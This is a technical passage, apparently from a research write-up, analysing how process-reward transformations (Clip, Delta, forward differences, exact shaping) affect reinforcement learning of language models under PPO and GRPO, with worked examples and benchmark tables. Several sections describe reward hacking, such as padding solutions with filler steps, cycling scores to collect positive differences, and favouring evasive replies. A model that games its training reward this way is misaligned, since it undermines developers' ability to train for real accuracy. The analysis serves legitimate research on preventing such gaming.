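Under Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues, a solution's return is $\alpha r_1 + \lambda \cdot \text{Correct}$, where $r_1$ is its first score, counted as 0 for a one-step solution because that earns only the success reward. The policy that maximizes this return may not be the most accurate one, but it cannot be much less accurate.

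As in the limit for Clip, $p^*$ is the success rate of the most accurate policy. Let $\bar r^*$ be its average first score, and let $p_\Delta$ and $\bar r_\Delta$ be the success rate and average first score of the policy with the highest Delta total. Then

$$\lambda p_\Delta + \alpha \bar r_\Delta \;\ge\; \lambda p^* + \alpha \bar r^*$$

$$p^* - p_\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\left(\bar r_\Delta - \bar r^*\right) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} = 0.2$$

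The second line holds because both averages lie between 0 and 1. The same proof covers forward differences that keep the last score, with $r_K$ in place of $r_1$.

A loss of 20 percentage points would require the accurate policy's first steps to score 0 and the other policy's to score 1. If average first scores range from 0.90 to 0.98, the loss is at most 1.6 points. This limit does not grow with the number of steps, unlike the limit for Clip. With Clip applied first, the total contains only the first clipped score, which lies between $-\eta$ and 0, so the limit falls to $\alpha\eta/\lambda$, or 10 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5.

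Delta's total also avoids Clip's bias against long, uncertain work. In the earlier comparison, a careful ten-step approach succeeded 45% of the time and a guess 40%, but Clip rewarded the guess more, even though every score equalled the true chance of success. Under Delta's total, the careful approach is worth 2.25 + 0.45 = 2.70, while the guess is worth 2.0 as a single step or 2.4 if the policy splits it into two.

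It distorts the odds between correct solutions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a two-step answer whose first step scores 0.9 rise by a factor of $e^{9}$, about 8,100, relative to an equally correct one-step answer. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes one-line answers rare even for questions that need only one line.

### Why the update does not follow the total

A policy-gradient method may ignore the rewards before step $k$ only because step $k$ could not have affected them. Under Delta, it could. The reward for step $k-1$ is $r_{k-1} - r_k$, which contains the score of step $k$ with a minus sign. Leaving out the coefficient $\alpha$, the rewards that the method ignores at an intermediate step $k$ add up to

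$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{k-1} - r_k) = r_1 - r_k$$

The return-to-go from step $k$ contributes $+r_k$. Adding the ignored part back gives $r_1$, so the score of step $k$ cancels. By the time the policy writes step 2, $r_1$ is already fixed, and it acts as a baseline from then on. The true gradient of the total is therefore

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(s_1 \mid p_0)\,(\alpha r_1 + \lambda\,\text{Correct}) + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(s_k \mid p_{k-1})\,\lambda\,\text{Correct}\right]$$

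Step scores have no weight after the first step. The published update gives every step except the last a weight of its own score.

We can see the cause by giving the same rewards one step later. A program can then compute each reward as soon as the policy has written the step that receives it. The table uses the five scores from before, with $\alpha = 1$ and without the success reward.

| Step | Step score | Delta reward | Return-to-go | Same reward, paid one step later | Return-to-go |
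| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both versions add up to 0.9. In the delayed version, the return-to-go at each step from step 2 onward is the previous step's score, which does not depend on the step being judged, so the expected update follows the total. In Delta's version, the bad third step gets a low weight, as Gao and colleagues wanted, but only because the method ignores the 0.5 reward that this step produced for step 2.

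So the published update is the one given by raw step scores with a discount factor of 0 plus the success reward with a discount factor of 1, not the gradient of Delta's total. Each step is credited only with its own score and the full success reward.

In expectation, this is close to the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, which *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) restates for sampled solutions as the outcome of the whole solution plus the step's own progress. The estimate before the step is only a baseline in that reward. Without it, and with the PRM in place of the prover, the reward is the same as Delta's weight for every step but the last. The difference that Gao and colleagues take in Delta therefore serves to cancel later scores, not to measure progress.

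*Satori-SWE* (2025), which trains a model to revise software patches, analyses forward differences for a policy that looks only one revision ahead. It proves that such a policy never lowers the patch's score. Subtracting the old patch's score does not change which revision this policy prefers, because every candidate revision starts from the same old patch. The proof does not establish that the policy is optimal for the original task.

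The limit of 0.2 holds for the total but not for the update, because under the update a policy can give up as much as 0.2 at every step. Suppose a solution involves five decisions before the final answer. At each, the PRM scores a sound step 0.1 and a flawed step 0.9, and the flawed step lowers the chance of success by 0.14. The flawed step gains 0.8 in score and loses 5 × 0.14 = 0.7 in expected success reward, so the update favours it all five times, and the chance of success drops from 0.80 to 0.10. The policy that maximizes the total takes the flawed step only at the first decision, and its chance of success is 0.66.

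This example works only if the PRM makes the same serious error five times. A PRM that ranks the possible next steps by their chances of success causes no such loss, and its scores reinforce the right choices. But the guarantee for the update depends on the quality of the PRM, unlike the guarantee for the total, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1.

### Delta as look-ahead advice

An older branch of shaping theory covers Delta almost exactly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that a developer can give hints about particular actions. Their *look-ahead advice* is

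$$F(s, a, s', a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy takes next. For text, the state is the prefix $p_{k-1}$ and the action is the step $s_k$. Set $\gamma = 1$, let the potential of a step be its negated score, $\Phi(p_{k-1}, s_k) = -r_k$, and give the last step a potential of 0. The advice is then $r_k - r_{k+1}$ for every step up to the third-to-last, $r_{K-1}$ for the second-to-last and 0 for the last, which is Delta. The minus sign in the potential explains the order of subtraction.

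Look-ahead advice can change the ranking of actions because it shifts the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, and $\Phi(s,a)$ depends on the action. Forbes and colleagues note that the invariance guarantee holds only if training adds $\Phi(s,a)$ back to the value when the policy chooses an action. Delta omits this correction.

Adding back the potential would defeat Delta's purpose. The advised value of a step is its chance of success times $\lambda$, plus its score. The potential is minus the score, so adding it back leaves only the success term. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, found the same problem in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which updates the policy from complete episodes. They show that look-ahead advice biases the policy gradient, and that removing the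 bias makes training identical to REINFORCE without advice. After the first step, Delta's scores influence training only through this bias.

Xiao and colleagues keep some of the advice's influence by switching to an actor-critic method, in which a second network, the critic, estimates future returns. They add the potential back to each update while the critic is still learning, and the critic's errors let the advice affect training. Once the critic has settled, the effect vanishes. Gao and colleagues' PPO also trains a critic, but without the added term, so the bias stays however good the critic becomes.

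*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows what can happen when the correction is left out and the advice is bad. An agent had up to 100 moves to cross a grid to a goal, and the advice rewarded it for moving away from the goal. The experiment used a version of the method that learns the potential. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent converged to the optimal policy with the correction but not without it. A PRM gives much better advice than that, but the experiment confirms that an action-dependent potential can lead training to a suboptimal policy even though its rewards are differences.

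Wiewiora and colleagues' second form, *look-back advice*, subtracts the potential of the previous action instead:

$$F(s, a, s_{\text{prev}}, a_{\text{prev}}) = \Phi(s, a) - \gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{\text{prev}}, a_{\text{prev}})$$

With the plain step score as the potential and no discount, this is the forward difference. Xiao and colleagues prove that look-back advice needs no correction in an actor-critic method, because the subtracted term is fixed before the policy acts and is therefore a baseline. (Their proof is for tasks without an end. A solution that ends still needs a terminal potential of zero.)

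They also compared the forms on a standard control problem, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The advice favoured pushing in the direction the car was already moving. The car learned to reach the goal in all ten runs with look-back advice, four of ten with look-ahead advice, and one of ten without advice. They suspect that look-ahead advice does worse because it relies on an estimate of a future action. Ten runs on a toy problem are weak evidence about language models, but the results are consistent with the theory that the direction of the difference matters.

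### Finishing or writing filler

Because the update differs from the total, it can give a filler step more weight than finishing. Suppose the model could write its last step now and be right with probability 0.8. Delta gives the last step no process reward, so finishing has an expected weight of 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, all from the success reward. If the model instead writes a filler step that the PRM scores 0.9, and then finishes with the same chance of success, the filler step has an expected weight of 0.9 + 4.0 = 4.9.

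Both options have the same baseline, so training raises the probability of filler relative to finishing. After the filler step, the model has the same choice again, and filler still has an advantage of 0.9. Delta's total doesn't favor filler, because its process part was fixed at the first step.

With raw scores, this advantage would grow with the length of the padding, but Delta keeps it at 0.9 per choice. This could limit padding in three ways.

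- Useful work still wins. A step that also scores 0.9 but raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.85 is worth 0.9 + 4.25 = 5.15, more than filler.
- The length limit costs the policy something. If the risk of never finishing exceeds 0.9/4.0, or 22.5%, filler is worth less than finishing.
- The KL penalty counts against filler at every later choice, while the later process rewards no longer count in its favour.

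The third effect can be worked out. Suppose the reference model writes filler with probability $\varepsilon$ at each such point, and the trained policy does so with probability $x$. Training reaches a balance when

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + \frac{0.9 - C(x)}{\beta}, \qquad C(x) = \frac{\beta}{1-x}\left[x \ln\frac{x}{\varepsilon} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

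$C(x)$ is the expected KL penalty from all later choices if the policy writes filler now, and $1/(1-x)$ is the average number of those choices. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the equation gives $x \approx 0.35$, or about one filler step for every two solutions. For a model that already pads a little ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), $x \approx 0.77$, or 3.4 filler steps per solution. With raw scores and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, no value of $x$ satisfies the equation. Each filler step adds 0.9 to the reward and at most 0.69 to the KL penalty, so the policy pads until it reaches the length limit.

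Applying Clip before Delta removes filler's advantage over finishing. A filler step's clipped score is at most 0, so filler is worth at most 4.0, the same as finishing, and less if its score is below the threshold. But the combination can discourage necessary steps. At a threshold of 0.5, a difficult but necessary step scored 0.3 has a clipped score of −0.2, so the policy writes it only if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points over finishing immediately.

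Another fix is to reward the last step with its score too. Finishing would then be worth 4.0 plus the PRM's score for the finished solution. If that score averages 0.8, finishing is worth 4.8 and filler 4.9, which nearly closes the gap. Gao and colleagues' printed gradient already includes this score, so the prediction of extra padding applies only to their reward formula and Theorem 1.

Delta's update should also lead to more steps, because writing the end of a solution as two steps instead of one earns the first half its own score. Clip should lead to fewer steps. Neither change necessarily lowers accuracy. The 2025 paper by Forbes and colleagues divides invariance into two requirements, that every optimal action stays optimal and that every suboptimal action stays suboptimal. Finishing and writing harmless filler are equally good under the success reward, but Delta's update favours filler.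 This violates the first requirement, because finishing is no longer optimal, without making any wrong answer more attractive.

All of this is a prediction. The published Delta runs were stable for five epochs and did not repeat the collapse seen under raw scores, which is consistent with filler having a small, bounded advantage. But Gao and colleagues report no step counts for Delta, so the runs don't show whether mild padding occurred. Counting the steps per solution under Delta, under Clip followed by Delta, and under the success reward alone would test the prediction. Delta should have the highest count, and the gap should widen if the KL coefficient is below 0.1.

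### Paying only for improvement

Gao and colleagues cap the scores first and take differences afterwards. This order is essential, because capping the differences themselves breaks the cancellation.

Taking Delta differences first and then capping them at zero would even penalize recovery. In the five-step example, the only negative Delta reward is the −0.3 at step 3, which is negative because step 4 scores higher. Setting every positive difference to 0 leaves the solution with a process return of −0.3 for recovering from its mistake, while a solution whose scores kept falling would not be penalized.

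The more tempting version is to take forward differences and pay only the positive ones, so that the policy earns something for progress and loses nothing for a setback. The sum is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(r_k - r_{k-1},\, 0) = (r_K - r_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(r_{k-1} - r_k,\, 0)$$

The last term is the sum of all the declines, and it has no upper limit. If a policy's scores go from 0.9 to 0.5 and back to 0.9, it earns 0.4 and can repeat the round trip. Thirteen round trips earn 5.2, more than a correct answer does. The policy could do this by writing a wrong line, retracting it and writing another.

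Small fluctuations in score are enough to earn reward. If the scores of filler steps alternate between 0.90 and 0.93, every second step earns 0.03 without advancing the solution.

Several papers from 2026 on other kinds of tasks use a *running maximum* instead, giving a reward only when a score exceeds every earlier score. *RARM* (2026), on robots that handle objects, estimates task progress by comparing recent camera frames with a reference recording. Using the similarity scores directly made the reward jitter from step to step, so the robot earns a reward only when it reaches a new highest progress value and the match is confident enough. This means repeat visits to the same stage earn nothing.

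In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026), a program chooses which measurements to take and earns a reward each time it finds a new record in the material's response. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last records. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents. It matches the steps of a failed attempt to those of a successful attempt at the same task and credits each position in the successful attempt at most once, in order.

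The table compares the three rules for a question scored 0.5 and a solution that goes back and forth.

| Step | Step score | Signed difference | Positive difference only | Running maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A running maximum stops the cycle but does not keep the optimal policy. Its rewards sum to the highest score the solution reached minus $r_0$, and that highest score depends on the policy. A solution that reaches 0.95 at the third step and then goes wrong keeps the whole reward, whereas with signed differences it would lose that reward as its score fell. Wang and colleagues, who studied generated rewards for simple games, similarly note that one-time milestone bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still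 change which course of action the agent prefers. With scores between 0 and 1 and a success reward of 5, the policy that is optimal under the running maximum again loses at most 20 percentage points of accuracy.

Noise in the scores also leaves a small reward for length. If the score of each filler step is drawn uniformly between 0.85 and 0.95, the highest of $n$ scores averages $0.85 + 0.1\,n/(n+1)$, which is 0.90 for one filler step and 0.94 for nine. The microscopy paper does not address this problem because it uses stored responses as noise-free measurements. The confidence threshold in *RARM* reduces the problem by ignoring doubtful matches.

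For text, a developer could make the running maximum keep the optimal policy exactly by subtracting the accumulated total at the last step, as with any other step reward.

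## How much learning signal each transformation leaves

Subtracting the accumulated total at the last step keeps the optimal policy, but it also removes nearly all the learning signal from the step scores. With no discount and a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards from step $k$ onward sum to $-\Phi(p_{k-1})$, minus the potential of the prefix before step $k$. The policy has already written that prefix, so the sum is the same whatever it writes next.

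The table shows this for the five-step solution used earlier, with the question alone scored 0.5.

| Step | Step score | Shaping reward | Return-to-go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Each step's return-to-go is the negative of the previous step's score. Step 3, the mistake, has −0.8 because step 2 scored 0.8, and a flawless third step would have had the same value. Step 4 has the highest return-to-go of the five only because it follows the mistake.

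### Exact shaping as a baseline

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves that exact shaping is equivalent to a baseline. Substituting the shaped value $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ into the policy gradient gives the original task's formula with $\Phi(s)$ as its baseline, so shaping changes only the noise in the update.

Subtracting the potential as a baseline can reduce noise a lot, and the size of the potential affects how much. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time from some prefix, the PRM scores that prefix 0.9, and a right answer earns 5. Without a baseline, the weight on the next step is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its average square, a rough measure of noise, is 22.5. Subtracting the score of 0.9 lowers this to 15.2. Subtracting five times the score, which is the true expected reward, lowers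 it to 2.25.

However, PPO already trains a critic to supply a baseline. Once the critic has learned the shaped returns, it predicts 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6 from this prefix, and the final weight is the same as without shaping. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that this holds in general, because shaping lowers the value of an action and the value of the state by the same $\Phi(s)$, leaving their difference unchanged. A PRM used as a baseline helps only while its estimates are better than the critic's. It could still be useful early in training, because the critic has to learn from the policy's own attempts and the PRM does not.

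### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The same limit appears in a different family of algorithms. Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose estimates for each state start higher by $\Phi(s)$.

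If both learners go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts. The proof is by induction. Before any update, neither learner's estimates have changed. Now suppose the changes have been equal so far. For example, the learners might move from a state with potential 0.8 to one with potential 0.3, with no task reward, no discount and no earlier changes. The shaped learner receives 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and its estimates for both states are 0, so its error is −0.5. The other learner receives nothing, but its estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, so its error is also −0.5. Any earlier changes would affect both errors by the same amount, so the next changes are equal too.

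The two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Both learners behave the same way under any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state, and Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules work this way.

Starting values influence what a learner tries first, but experience gradually overwrites them. The early benefit also depends on the learner's initial estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the ideal potential, $V^*$, on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner converged quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. Müller and Kudenko also point out that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training.

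### When no attempt succeeds

Exact shaping helps least on questions that the policy almost never solves, which is where developers most want process rewards. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider tasks that give a reward only at a goal. With a terminal potential of zero, every attempt that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came, so the shaping rewards give no persistent push towards the goal.

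If a policy solves a question 5% of the time, a batch of eight solutions contains no right answer about 66% of the time. Under exact shaping, all eight solutions in such a batch have a return of $-\Phi(q)$. The update still moves the policy, because every step gets a negative weight, but the weight doesn't show which step was better. These movements cancel when averaged over many batches.

Cipollone and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an attempt. One learner gathers experience while training on the shaped rewards, which are biased. A second learner trains on the original rewards using the same experience, so it still converges to the original optimum. This requires an algorithm that can learn from another policy's attempts. PPO learns from the current policy's own solutions, so a developer could not simply add a second learner to Gao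 and colleagues' setup.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Differences do carry information about individual steps if training does not use the full return-to-go. PPO usually estimates the weight on each step with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. Let $R_k$ be the reward for step $k$ and $V$ the critic's estimate of the return still to come, with $V = 0$ after the last step. Without a discount, the method computes

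$$\delta_k = R_k + V(p_k) - V(p_{k-1}), \qquad \hat A_k = \delta_k + \lambda_{\text{GAE}}\,\delta_{k+1} + \lambda_{\text{GAE}}^2\,\delta_{k+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the weight $\lambda$ on the success reward. Schulman and colleagues observe that $\delta_k$ is a shaped reward, with the critic's estimate as the potential. $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ then acts as an extra discount that reduces the weight of distant shaped rewards.

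At $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 1$, the sum telescopes to the full return-to-go minus $V(p_{k-1})$, so the estimates serve only as a baseline. At $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0$, only $\delta_k$ remains, and the estimate for the prefix ending at step $k$ has full weight.

Suppose a developer adds exact shaping with the PRM's scores while the critic is untrained and outputs 0. Leaving out the success reward, the weight on step $k$ is

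$$-\Phi(p_{k-1}) + (1-\lambda_{\text{GAE}})\left[\Phi(p_k) + \lambda_{\text{GAE}}\,\Phi(p_{k+1}) + \lambda_{\text{GAE}}^2\,\Phi(p_{k+2}) + \dots\right]$$

The step's own score has a coefficient of $1-\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$. The table gives the weights for the five scores if $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ applies once per step.

| Step | Step score | $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0$ | $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0.95$ | $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 1$ |
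| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.82 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

If step 3 had scored 0.9 instead of 0.3, its weight would be 0.6 higher in the first of these columns, 0.03 higher in the second and unchanged in the third.

Language-model training usually applies $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ once per token. If steps are 50 tokens long and the potential stays constant within a step, a value of 0.95 shrinks the next step's difference to 8% of its size. The last token of step 3 then has a weight of about −0.48, close to the first extreme, while the first token of the step has a weight of only about −0.04. Most of the signal therefore falls on the end of the step.

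Forward differences need a low $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ to carry step-level signal, but Delta relies on Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues, which assumes full returns. With a low $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ and an untrained critic, Delta would weight each step by little more than its immediate reward, so a bad step 3 would increase the weight on step 2. This stops once the critic can predict the next step's score. Gao and colleagues do not list $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ among their training settings, so it is unclear how closely their runs followed the theorem.

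### Why the signal is a bias

When $V$ is the policy's true value, every later $\delta$ averages zero, whichever step the policy wrote at $k$, so ignoring those terms removes only noise. When $V$ is wrong, the later terms correct the error. Suppose the PRM scores a prefix 0.9, but the policy succeeds from there only 40% of the time, and a right answer earns 1. The step that produced the prefix gets credit for the full 0.9, and the later $\delta$ terms sum to $-0.5$ on average. The weight on that step includes this loss when $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 1$ but not when $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0$, so training with $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0$ favours the step too much.

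Schulman and colleagues therefore call the estimate unbiased at low $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ only if $V$ is the policy's true value. In their experiments with simulated robots, $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0$ caused too much bias and gave poor results. The policy improved fastest with values between 0.92 and 0.98 on a pole-balancing task, and the best values for two-legged walking were between 0.96 and 0.99. Their $V$ kept learning from the policy's attempts, but a frozen PRM does not, so its errors would not shrink.

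The PRM that Gao and colleagues trained could not equal the policy's true value, because its any-of-eight labels measure a different model's success. A PRM that did equal the true value would add no new preference, because the expected update would be the same as with the success reward alone. Similarly, in the analysis of Setlur and colleagues, a policy that serves as its own prover adds nothing. Any preference a PRM adds to those of the success reward must therefore change the expected gradient.

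Even this departure is temporary if the critic trains on the shaped returns. The potential and the critic's estimate enter the weight as a sum, which approaches the policy's true value as the critic learns. The PRM's influence therefore vanishes at every $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$, whereas under Delta it remains.

### One number for the whole response

Standard GRPO has no critic and does not use GAE. After subtracting the group's average from a response's reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation and gives every token in the response the resulting weight. Under this scheme, only the sum of the process rewards matters:

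- Delta reduces to the first step's score, and Clip followed by Delta to the first clipped score.
- Forward differences reduce to the last score minus a constant.
- Exact shaping reduces to a constant. It cancels completely when GRPO subtracts the average, so it does not even reduce noise.
- Clip reduces to the total penalty.

Under Delta, GRPO gives a solution with a strong opening a higher weight on all its tokens, including those in a bad third step. With the same total, PPO gives step 3 its own weight, so results for Delta from one algorithm do not apply to the other.

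Dividing by the standard deviation can also give small differences in process reward as much weight as the difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose all eight solutions to a question are wrong, and under Delta four have a first score of 0.90 and four have 0.98. GRPO turns this gap of 0.08 into weights of −1 and +1, the same weights it would give to four wrong and four right solutions under the success reward. Under Clip, suppose seven honest attempts each lose 0.3 and one evasive reply loses nothing. The evasive reply gets a weight of 2.65, as large as that of a single right answer among seven wrong ones. It would get the same weight if the honest attempts had lost only 0.03. A developer could avoid this by applying no process reward to groups without a right answer, but those are the groups where the success reward gives no learning signal.

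GRPO has no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal, as they are for eight wrong solutions under exact shaping. For this reason, Feng and colleagues removed questions that their model solved in all eight attempts.

GRPO does give some credit to separate parts of a response. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that when several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, the combined update on those tokens is the same as if each token carried the average reward of the responses that share it. The paper also found that such overlaps are frequent in training. A shared opening that usually leads to right answers therefore gains probability. This does not restore Delta's step-level signal, because responses that share a first step also share its score, so their average contains no information about later steps.

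Recovering that signal requires changing the algorithm. Feng and colleagues also use their before-and-after comparison of answers to decide which parts of the response the final-answer reward applies to. If the call turned a right answer into a wrong one, the penalty falls on the code and the text after it, and the earlier reasoning receives none. Their rule can set a token's weight to zero but never reverse its sign. Removing this rule lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 72.0% to 70.0%. The rule covers only the final-answer reward, so the experiment supports finer credit in general but does not test differenced step scores.

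### Ties under Clip

Clip loses information differently. At a threshold of 0.5, steps that score 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect on training. Under the any-of-eight labels, a well-trained PRM gives about 0.57 to a prefix from which the completer succeeds 10% of the time, and almost 1 to a prefix from which it succeeds 90% of the time. Clip would therefore not penalize a step that drops the chance of success from 90% to 10%.

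Below the threshold, the penalty still depends on the score, so a step scored 0.1 loses 0.2 more than one scored 0.3. The threshold determines how many steps carry any signal, as the five scores show.

| Threshold | Steps with a penalty | Reward for step 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| 0.95 | 5 of 5 | −0.65 | −1.45 |

A higher threshold breaks more ties but brings back the length penalty. Clip followed by Delta has the same ties, but its penalties do not accumulate over the steps, so a high threshold does less harm there than with Clip alone.

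At a low threshold, the signal is sparse. If 5% of steps score below it, about 60% of ten-step solutions contain no penalized step, so their process return is 0. These solutions can still influence training through the baseline. If the critic predicts a penalty of 0.1 and the step receives none, the step's advantage rises by 0.1. Clip can therefore favour steps that avoid a low score, but it cannot rank those steps against each other.

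### The weight on a bad step

The last table compares the six rewards at step 3. The middle columns give the return-to-go from step 3 with the step's actual score of 0.3 and with a score of 0.9, while the other four scores stay the same. The difference between these two returns is the signal that full returns carry about the step itself. The threshold is 0.5, the question scores 0.5, and all figures exclude the success reward.

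| Reward | Step 3's reward alone | Return-to-go, score 0.3 | Return-to-go, score 0.9 | Total for the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Delta | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip-Delta | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward difference | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Exact shaping | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Delta keeps the full gap of 0.6 that raw scores have, without the 1.3 that later steps add. Clip and Clip-Delta keep a third of the gap. Forward differences and exact shaping keep none of it under full returns, though a low $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ would bring the weight on step 3 close to the −0.5 in the first column. Holding the other scores fixed slightly understates the signal from forward differences, because a real mistake at step 3 would probably also lower the last score, and therefore the return-to-go.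 Under exact shaping with full returns, a mistake can lower the weight on step 3 only by making the final answer wrong.

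## Do capped and differenced rewards improve training?

Clip and Delta prevent the collapse that raw step scores cause, but the evidence that they beat the success reward alone is much weaker.

Gao and colleagues first tested capping and differencing on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had collapsed when trained on raw scores. They trained it for five epochs and measured its accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding and with sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.

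| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With standardized step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With standardized step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip-Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

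Standardizing the scores (subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation) only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell sharply from the third epoch. Steps that score above average still earn a positive reward, so the policy can gain by writing more of them.

In their paper on *PRPO*, a method that adds step scores to GRPO, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) report a similar delay. When they standardized scores against the current batch of solutions, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose to 64.0%, then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. They suggest that once most steps score well, a sound step that scores just below average gets a large negative weight. For example, if the scores average 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a step scored 0.93 gets a weight of −3.

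Clip, Delta and Clip-Delta showed no such fall, and Clip-Delta also stayed stable on five other models. Cheng and colleagues had independently seen summed step scores collapse, so the failure these repairs prevent is real. The evidence for stability comes from five epochs of training with a success reward of 5 and a fairly strong KL penalty, so it does not rule out a later collapse like the one Ding and colleagues saw.

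### The size of the gain

Gao and colleagues then compared Clip-Delta against the success reward alone on six Qwen models. The table gives the difference on MATH in percentage points. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is right.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.86 | +1.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | +0.68 | +1.84 | +0.12 |
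| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.40 | +1.78 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | −0.42 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.22 | +1.27 | +0.14 |
| Average | +0.36 | +1.24 | +0.12 |

Gao and colleagues claim an improvement for every model on every measure except the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B, but their figures contain other exceptions. Pass@16 fell from 83.40% to 83.22% for Qwen2-7B and did not change for Qwen2-1.5B. On GSM8K, a benchmark of simpler word problems, the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-7B fell from 87.72% to 87.64%.

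Most of these differences are small compared with the sampling error. The standard MATH test set has 5,000 problems, and all but one of the greedy scores that Gao and colleagues report are multiples of 0.02 points, as a set of that size implies. At an accuracy of 31%, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{5000}} \approx 0.65 \text{ points}$$

The largest greedy gain is 0.86 points, or 43 problems. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.92 points. It is smaller here because both policies answered the same problems, and would be about 0.63 points if they disagreed on a fifth of them.

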